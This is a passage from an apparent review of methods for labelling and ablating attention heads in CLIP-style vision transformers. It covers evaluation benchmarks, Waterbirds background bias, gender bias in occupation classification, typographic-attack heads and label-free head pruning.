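The shares are much higher, even though requiring three judges to agree should have lowered them. The ranking also changes, with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 second in the hand check and fifth with the model judges. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote broader labels the second time, which would also explain why the author and the model judges agreed so well in 2025. Whatever the reason, the percentages reflect the labelling procedure as much as the models. Only the LAION ViT-L/14, in first place, and the DataComp ViT-B/32, in last, keep the same rank under both procedures.

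### Removing the high-scoring heads

Madasu and colleagues then tested whether high-scoring heads affect the model's performance more than low-scoring ones. They set the attention weights of all high-scoring heads to zero, measured zero-shot accuracy, and did the same for the low-scoring heads. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100, with head counts from the published lists.

| Model and training data | Heads removed (high / low) | Intact | Without high-scoring heads | Without low-scoring heads |
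|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 8 / 4 | 65.08% | 56.07% | 62.39% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 11 / 8 | 54.95% | 53.14% | 53.72% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10 / 4 | 68.22% | 51.70% | 65.38% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 13 / 6 | 76.92% | 65.55% | 72.51% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16 / 11 | 78.28% | 75.66% | 77.55% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 21 / 3 | 83.37% | 80.07% | 83.25% |

Removing the high-scoring heads did more damage than removing the low-scoring heads in all six models. Across seven image datasets, it left accuracy lower in 37 of 42 comparisons, with one tie.

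But the high-scoring group always had more heads, seven times as many in the last row. Dividing each loss by the number of heads makes the difference much smaller for some models. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the loss is still 1.7 points per high-scoring head and 0.7 per low-scoring head. For the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, the losses are 0.9 and 0.7, and for the DataComp model they are almost equal.

As a second control, the team removed the same number of heads, chosen at random from outside the high-scoring group, and repeated this five times. Accuracy fell much less than when they removed the high-scoring heads. But the control apparently didn't match the heads' layers, and the last layers have the largest direct effects. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which lost the most accuracy, 6 of the 10 high-scoring heads are in the final layer, compared with 1 of the 4 low-scoring heads.

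The clearest exception is the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, tested on CIFAR-10. Removing its 13 high-scoring heads lowered accuracy from 82.82% to 78.91%, and removing 6 low-scoring heads lowered it to 75.38%. Low-scoring heads also mattered slightly more on CIFAR-10 in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and in the DataComp model, so a head with a muddled list of texts can evidently still help a model classify images. On a dataset of pet breeds, both ViT-L/14 models became more accurate whichever group the team removed.

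These results show how important a head is, but a head can be important even if its label is wrong. A more relevant experiment removed only the heads with a particular label. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing the location heads cut accuracy at naming the country shown in a photo from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. Only one of this model's high-scoring heads is labeled "Locations", so a single head may account for the whole drop. This is the best evidence in the paper that a label can describe what a head does. A similar test for objects was much less decisive. Removing object heads from a ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 86.02%, and removing location heads lowered it to 87.02%.

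Setting attention weights to zero also gives later layers unfamiliar input, so some of the damage may be what Li and Janson called spoofing.

### The nearest text wins, even if it is far away

TextSpan always finds some match for a head, even if no sentence in the pool describes it. In the 64-dimensional space of a head in ViT-L/14, the best of 3,498 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with a given direction. The best of 1.35 million, the size of SITH's concept list, reaches about 0.55. These are only rough baselines because real text vectors cluster together, but they show why a larger pool makes every part look better described.

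A label can also be only partly right because a text is missing from the pool. *From Weights to Concepts* gives the example of a direction for "a red apple" when the pool contains only "red" and "apple". Ranking by similarity may put either word first, and someone who reads only the top word would think the direction represents red in general or apples in general. A sparse sum of both words avoids this if the reader looks at both.

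The pool of sentences could also bias comparisons between models. Gandelsman and colleagues extended theirs to suit patterns in OpenCLIP models, and *Pruning the Paradox* seems to use the same pool, since its texts include the same garbled "Intrica wood carvingte". The LAION ViT-L/14, whose heads the 2023 paper labelled, has the largest share of heads with a perfect score. Its heads may be the most coherent, or the pool may contain more sentences that suit them. Recomputing the scores with a pool written for another model would help to show which explanation is right.

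*LINE* gives a rough idea of how much a fixed vocabulary misses when labelling neurons. The method starts with the 1,000 ImageNet class names. A language model then proposes new labels, based on how strongly images generated from earlier labels activated the neuron. For one neuron, the search went from "pool table" and "dumbbell", which were on the starting list, to "weightlifting". On average, the method chose a label from outside the starting list for 25% of neurons, and for 44% in one network.

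Methods that generate free-text descriptions still depend on their starting list. *LINE* did poorly on a feature related to graduation clothes, and its developers attribute this partly to its starting list of ImageNet names, none of which led the search toward the right concept.

Whether a description fits depends on the images as much as the words. A colour head looks quite different on black-and-white sketches. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a similar finding for the language model BERT, whose neurons seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another. They recommend testing a description on data other than the data that produced it, since it can otherwise fit accidents of one dataset. Even this test would miss a role that appears in neither dataset.

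### Drawing pictures of the description

A direct way to test a neuron's label is to make images of what it names and see whether the neuron responds. *CoSy* turned this into a benchmark in 2024:

1. Give the description to an image generator and produce a set of images, for example 50.
2. Record the neuron's activations on these images, $A_1$, and on a control set of ordinary photos, $A_0$.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

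It uses two scores:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbb{1}[a<b], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{A}_1-\bar{A}_0}{\text{std}(A_0)}.$$

AUC is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control photo does, so 0.5 is chance. MAD is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of images, in standard deviations of the control activations.

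The benchmark passes a basic check. For output neurons, whose meanings are known, the correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and randomly chosen names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The table gives the average AUC for 50 neurons near the end of each network. The INVERT method picks the dataset label whose images the neuron best separates from the rest.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
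|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC, while MILAN is at a disadvantage because it often gives descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can't draw well.

The scores also vary with the set-up. When *LINE* repeated the benchmark on 100 neurons of a ViT-B/16, INVERT scored 0.79 instead of 0.89. LINE scored 0.94 on both this model and DINOv3. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored 0.76 on DINOv3. But LINE searches for labels with the same image generator the benchmark uses. When it searched with a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

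### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues found a more basic problem, which they illustrate with a neuron that responds only to pets. The neuron is active for the two dogs and the cat in the test images, but not for the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron.

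| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the label "animal" can score as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" can score as well as "pet" on precision. The most common kind of user study asks people whether a label fits a neuron's top images. This measures only recall, so it rewards labels that are too broad.

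The team turned this into two tests for measures of label quality. One test randomly deletes half of the positive examples from a neuron's correct label, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The other randomly adds positive examples until their number doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of 18 measures clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

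Both of CoSy's scores failed on narrow labels. After the deletion, the version of AUC that it uses fell for only 53% of neurons, and MAD for only 60%. To see why, suppose that 100 of 1,000 control photos show pets, and that the neuron is equally active for every pet and silent otherwise. Generated images of dogs activate the neuron more than the 900 photos without pets do, which gives an AUC of 0.9. Generated images of assorted pets get the same score. The scores can't show that "dog" leaves out the cats, because CoSy never checks which control photos fit the label.

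Scoring with generated images inherently has this problem, and it affects polysemantic neurons most, because a label that describes only one of their meanings can get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest also measuring recall on real photos.

For this reason, *LINE* also reports the correlation, across a whole dataset, between a neuron's activations and how well each image fits the label, as scored by SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. LINE has the best average on this measure too, but it is only about 0.05, compared with an AUC of 0.95. Its labels reliably describe something that activates the neuron but predict very little of its activity on ordinary photos.

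Neither kind of score applies directly to an attention head, because both require one number per image and a head outputs a vector. Projecting that vector onto a single text direction would give one number, but the score would then test only that text and not the head's full description.

### Human raters and 1,000 descriptions

Measuring a correlation with human judgements is expensive because someone has to decide whether each image fits the label. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of a full comparison at $108,000 and reduced it to $720. They used SigLIP to guess which images would affect the correlation most, showed raters mostly those images, and then corrected for the uneven sampling.

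Raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images fit a label, raters would correctly accept 87 of them and wrongly accept 1,287 others. The team therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the votes. In this example, if two raters both say that an image fits the label, the probability that they are right is still only 31%.

The study covered 100 neurons in each of two networks, with five descriptions per neuron. The table shows the average correlations for MLP neurons in the last layer of a ViT-B/16. "Linear explanation" fits a neuron's whole range of activations, and is limited here to one concept per neuron. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to summarise the images that activate a neuron most.

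| Method | Human raters | SigLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.07 | 0.10 |

People and SigLIP ranked the methods in the same order. They agreed less on a ResNet-50, where people ranked Describe-and-Dissect second and SigLIP ranked it fourth. An automatic judge therefore seems good enough for finding the best method, at least among these five, but its scores are too high to accept as they are. The true correlations may lie between the two columns, because rater errors lower the human figures. Linear explanation's SigLIP score may also be inflated, because the method uses SigLIP to choose its concepts.

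Even the best human score, a correlation of 0.15, means the label accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Many of these neurons probably have no short description that would do much better.

Vocabulary also mattered in the automatic comparison. Methods that take their concepts from Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, did poorly, probably because Broden lacks the animal species that late neurons in an ImageNet model respond to. But the winning method beat MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect even though it chose from a fixed list and they can write any description. Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods lost because they concentrate on the strongest activations and are less consistent from neuron to neuron. For these neurons, describing the whole range of activations seems to have helped more than an unlimited choice of words.

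## Removing labelled parts, 2023 to 2026

A label for part of a network also implies how the model will behave without that part. If an attention head represents the location shown in a photo, removing it should make the model worse at naming countries, as Madasu and colleagues found for CLIP. Removing it should also make the model less likely to classify a bird by the background.

Correctly predicting the effect of removing a head supports its label but doesn't prove it, because removal deletes everything the head carries, including whatever the label leaves out. Suppose a head labelled "water" really responds to the colour blue. A model that mistakes land birds over lakes for waterbirds would improve without that head, just as the label "water" predicts. Telling the two labels apart requires photos for which they predict different results, such as land birds against a blue sky. Removing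 almost any head changes some answers, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of removing randomly chosen heads. If removing the labelled head changes nothing, the label may still be right, since other heads may carry the same information.

### Birds on the wrong background

The most common test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of one set of photos and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The model has to say whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. There are four groups, because either kind of bird can appear on water or on land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

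$$\min_{y,\,b}\ P(\hat{y} = y \mid y, b),$$

where $y$ is the kind of bird, $b$ the background and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer. Overall accuracy can hide a serious problem. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 gets 73.1% of all the photos right, but only 47.7% of landbirds on water.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists for CLIP's late heads, marked the heads that seemed to represent places, and replaced their direct effects with averages. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian and colleagues removed the ten components in each model that scored high for "location" but not for "bird". *From Weights to Concepts* applied SITH, which labels single directions within a head.

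The table gives all results as percentages. The last column shows how much more accurate the model is when the background matches the bird than when it doesn't. This difference is averaged over the two kinds of bird and calculated from the published group accuracies.

| Model | Parts removed | Worst group before | Worst group after | After random removal | Advantage of matching background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
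| CLIP ViT-B/16 | TextSpan place heads | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 (best of 5) | 37 → 18 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | TextSpan place heads | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 (best of 5) | 37 → 18 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | TextSpan place heads | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 (best of 5) | 29 → 15 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Ten location components | 50.7 | 74.4 | – | 41 → 9 |
| DeiT | Ten location components | 73.3 | 81.5 | – | 23 → 13 |
| DINO | Ten location components | 80.0 | 91.1 | – | 17 → 2 |
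| DINOv2 | Ten location components | 96.7 | 97.8 | – | 3 → 1 |
| Swin | Ten location components | 83.4 | 87.1 | – | 13 → 9 |
| MaxViT | Ten location components | 77.7 | 81.4 | – | 18 → 13 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | TextSpan place heads, zero-ablated | 47.9 | 68.0 | – | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | SITH background directions | 47.9 | 70.6 | 45.1 (average of 5) | – |

Removing the place heads from ViT-L/14 raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points, but removing random heads also helped. Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result, a gain of 10 points. In ViT-B/16, the best random removal gained 6.7 points, more than half the gain from removing the place heads. Reporting the best of five overstates the usual effect of random removal, but these results still show that a sizeable gain doesn't require a correct label.

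Removing the place-labelled parts raised ViT-H/14's worst-group accuracy by only 6 points, but it halved the model's dependence on the background, as it did in the two smaller models. The share of waterbirds recognised fell from 69.8% to 62.3% on water and rose from 37.2% to 43.3% on land. The model still misclassifies too many waterbirds as landbirds on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy combines that bias with the effect of the background, so it understates how well the place labels worked here. The group accuracies for random removal aren't published, so it is unclear how much random removal narrows the same difference.

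Balasubramanian and colleagues made their own version of the dataset, leaving out backgrounds that already contained birds, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others. All six models improved. CLIP changed the most, but its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land. Some loss is expected, because a matching background no longer helps a model that ignores backgrounds. In Swin and MaxViT, removing ten components reduced the difference between backgrounds by only about a quarter, which fits the earlier finding that these models spread each feature over many components. The researchers didn't test random removal for comparison in any of the six models.

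### Whether directions beat whole heads

Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how closely the five concepts for each of SITH's 4,096 directions related to backgrounds or locations. They then set the strength of every direction rated 3 or higher to zero. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 68.0% when they zero-ablated TextSpan's heads. They conclude that editing parts of a head works better than removing the whole head.

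The original TextSpan result reverses that ranking. Gandelsman and colleagues reached 72.9% on the worst group and 84.2% overall, while SITH reached 70.6% and 82.7%. On the worst group, the two TextSpan results differ by 4.9 points, and SITH beats the lower one by only 2.6, so how one removes a head seems to matter more here than whether one removes heads or directions. Gentile and colleagues had a reason to use zeros, since mean-ablation needs images and SITH is meant to work without them. Someone with unlabelled photos could do better with the older method. To settle the question, someone would have to mean-ablate SITH's directions too.

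The type of ablation may not explain the whole difference. Gandelsman and colleagues describe mean-ablation in their main text but refer to zeroing in the caption of one Waterbirds table. The two teams may also have disagreed about which heads represent places.

### Suppressing unsafe concepts

Gentile and colleagues also tried to stop CLIP from retrieving violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe content. They used the ViSU dataset, which pairs safe images and captions with unsafe versions. Whether the query is safe or unsafe, the model should return the matching safe item. The table shows how often that item was in the top ten results.

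| Query | OpenCLIP | With SITH's edits | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 75.1 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| Unsafe text | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The edits hardly helped with unsafe queries. Safe-CLIP, which was trained for this purpose, did far better. It did worse than the edited model on safe queries, and Gentile and colleagues present this as an advantage of SITH, but the unedited OpenCLIP model also beat Safe-CLIP on safe queries. Safe-CLIP starts from OpenAI's CLIP, so some of that difference may come from the original models.

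SITH changes only the image encoder's last four layers, which may be one reason for the small effect. An unsafe text query still goes through an unedited text encoder. The editing rule is also odd, because it changes directions moderately related to unsafe content more drastically than strongly related ones. The team set strongly related directions (rated 4 or 5) to zero, but gave moderately related ones (rated 3) a strength of −1, which reverses them.

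In a third experiment, the team strengthened directions whose concepts resembled a task's class names and weakened the others by up to 20%. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures and from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft. Random rescaling lowered all three slightly. The labels thus contain some information about which directions help, but the gains are small.

### Tracing gender bias to a single head

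A model can link gender with occupation, much as it can link birds with backgrounds. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked for the heads responsible for the gender link in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. They used 25,416 photos of people in 42 occupations from FACET, a fairness dataset. The unedited model named the occupation correctly for 64.3% of the photos. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

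The team measured bias within each occupation with Cramér's V. For $N$ photos, $G$ demographic groups and $K$ predicted occupations,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the predictions for the groups differ from what one would expect if group made no difference. V is 0 if men and women get the same mix of predictions. In an invented example with 100 male and 100 female doctors, if the model labelled 60 of the men and 20 of the women as doctors and everyone else as nurses, V would be 0.41. For real doctors it was 0.399.

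The audit found heads as follows:

1. For each head and occupation, average the head's output over all the photos.
2. Compare this average with CLIP's text vectors for the occupation and for demographic groups, such as "female person" and "woman".
3. Select heads whose output matches one group clearly better than the others and also relates to the occupation.
4. Mean-ablate the selected heads, and compare the result with ten random sets from the same layers.

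The team also added demographic and occupational terms to TextSpan's pool to check whether these terms would be among the top texts for the selected heads.

Four heads passed the test for gender. Removing them lowered the average V across occupations with significant gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy to 64.7%. Removing random heads instead left V at 0.381. Most of the effect on doctors came from one head in the last layer.

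| Removed | V for doctors | Female doctors labelled "doctor" | Female doctors labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.399 | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 0.237 | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| Layer 21, head 2 | 0.355 | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Layer 21, head 10 | 0.356 | 16.2% | 73.7% |
| Layer 22, head 14 | 0.402 | 13.4% | 78.8% |
| All four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 55.3% |

Two of the TextSpan lists that Gandelsman and colleagues published in 2023 for this model fit the results. The list for layer 21, head 2 starts with "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", and removing that head reduced the bias. The list for layer 22, head 14 is partly about silver, white and the play of light, and removing that head did not reduce the bias for doctors. In this case, the older labels would have been a better guide to which head to remove than the audit's own selection.

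The selection is partly circular, as Yasser and colleagues acknowledge. They tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds and kept the one that reduced V the most without lowering accuracy, using the same photos on which they report the result. They did no such search for the random sets. For gender this probably doesn't matter much, because the result is more than nine standard deviations from the random average, and a search of that size would typically reach three or four by luck. For age, the result is only about four standard deviations away, and average V fell only from 0.224 to 0.222.

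The age result also conflicts with the heads' label. When the team removed the three "age" heads, gender bias fell by 0.015, far more than age bias did. One of the three, layer 23, head 4, had already been identified as a gender head. For security guards, the occupation with the most age bias, removing the three heads made that bias slightly worse.

Removing the gender heads also had side effects. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors and fell by 5.4 for nurses, because the model labelled more nurses as doctors. Accuracy rose for 11 of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias and fell for 7. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend the method for diagnosis, not for removing bias.

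### Heads that react to writing

CLIP can mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "Goose" on the photo. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, by Bohan Liu and colleagues, looked for the heads behind such errors by training sparse dictionaries on the heads' outputs. An ordinary dictionary for a whole attention layer mixes the heads together. When the team trained one, the head that contributed most to a latent accounted for only 10% to 14% of it on average in the tested layers, not far above chance. They therefore gave each head its own encoder:

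$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_1x_1,\ \dots,\ W_Hx_H\bigr), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here $x_h$ is the output of head $h$, $\hat o$ is the reconstructed output of the whole attention block, and the notation omits bias terms inside the encoders. Every latent belongs to exactly one head, which makes the reconstruction error 17% to 23% higher than with the mixed dictionary.

The team scored each latent in two ways. The clarity score is the average CLIP similarity between the images that activate it most. Photos that have only their writing in common look quite different, so latents for writing should score low. The text attribution score uses ordinary images with a word printed in a strip along one edge. If the head gives patch $j$ an attention weight of $a_j$, and $g_j$ is how well that patch's value vector matches the latent, the latent's activation is $b=\sum_j a_j g_j$. Its sensitivity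 to the attention score $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b),$$

which is positive for patches that support the latent more than average. The final score compares the average positive value per patch inside the strip, $T$, with the average elsewhere, $O$:

$$\frac{T}{T+O}.$$

With $T = 0.3$ and $O = 0.1$, the score would be 0.75. A head's score is the average over its latents.

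To test the selected heads, the team made the class token attend only to itself in those heads, so that they no longer brought in anything from the image. The table gives average object accuracy over five CLIP models, on clean photos and on three sets of photos with misleading text. Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify are earlier defences that need labelled images.

| Method | Clean photos | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
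|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

The random comparison is the most thorough in this section. For each model, the team suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the chosen set. On a synthetic set of photos with misleading text, suppressing the heads chosen by clarity worked better than suppressing the best of the 20 random sets in all five models, though by only 0.2 points in the largest. Suppressing random sets also lowered accuracy on clean photos much more, by 4 to 12 points on average. The chosen heads therefore matter for misleading text and are mostly unnecessary for recognising objects. In the largest model, suppressing them still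 lowered accuracy on clean photos by 3.3 points. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

"Writing" is still an imprecise label. When Liu and colleagues replaced the printed words with scrambled glyphs, the text attribution score ranked the heads much as before, with a correlation of 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14. The score therefore responds to the form of writing, whether or not it is readable. In ViT-B/16, a blank border predicted which heads were worth suppressing about as well as real words did (a correlation of roughly 0.55 against 0.57), so some of that model's "writing" heads may attend to the edges of the image. In ViT-H/14, borders without text predicted this much less well than text did.

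The heads may still be able to tell words apart. In a test with 100 different words, 69% of the latents that responded to text in the last layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least five of their top ten images. That would be very unlikely if they responded only to the presence of letters. The label "letters", which TextSpan's results suggested in 2023, safely describes what these heads respond to, but the score behind it can't show whether a head distinguishes one word from another.

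TextSpan's lists can also miss such heads. In ViT-L/14, the two example latents with the highest text attribution scores are both in layer 23, head 13. The top texts that Gandelsman and colleagues found for this head include "Photo taken in a museum" and "Collage of vintage magazine clippings", but none mentions letters or words. Museums and magazines contain a lot of writing, so the list makes more sense to someone who already knows to look for writing.

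In both models where the team compared them, a simpler gradient score that uses no dictionary ranked the heads slightly better than the text attribution score did, so the dictionaries are less essential than they seem. The clarity score, however, needs a separate encoder for each head. When the team used a mixed dictionary instead, the score's correlation with the measured effect of suppressing a head fell from 0.71 to 0.49 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H/14.

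The results also don't transfer well to larger models that answer questions about images. Suppressing a random set of heads in those models worked about as well as suppressing the selected ones on the easy and medium attacks, and the two differed only on the hardest. Suppressing the selected heads presumably also makes CLIP worse at reading signs and product names, but the team left that for future work.

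### Removing heads without labels

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, chose heads purely by their effect on performance. They first tested a Chinese version of CLIP on image search, weakening each of the model's 144 heads in turn by multiplying its attention to the image patches by 0.1 and rescaling the weights. Weakening a single head raised average recall from 79.9% to as much as 81.1%. Weakening all the heads that had raised recall when weakened alone brought it to 82.5%. The gain was smaller on separate test photos, from 81.1% to 82.6%, so part of the first improvement came from choosing heads on the same data used to measure it.

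The full method uses 1,000 captioned images to search for a good combination of heads. One version tries many combinations and keeps those that best separate correct image-caption pairs from similar wrong ones. The other learns a weight for each head by gradient descent. With the first version, CLIP's ViT-B ranked the right photo first for 41.3% of captions in MS COCO, a standard set of captioned photos, up from 38.8%. For ViT-H, the share rose from 47.4% to 49.3%.

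These gains make the random results on Waterbirds less surprising. If some heads reduce accuracy on a task, removing a random set will sometimes remove those heads and raise accuracy, regardless of their labels. Removing heads chosen by label can raise accuracy for the same reason, so an improvement is more convincing when it appears in the groups or errors expected from the label.

Whether a head is unhelpful also depends on the images. In another search benchmark, Lin and colleagues' choice of heads, based on ordinary photos, raised average accuracy on natural images from 74.8% to 77.4% but lowered it on non-natural images from 17.1% to 14.6%.
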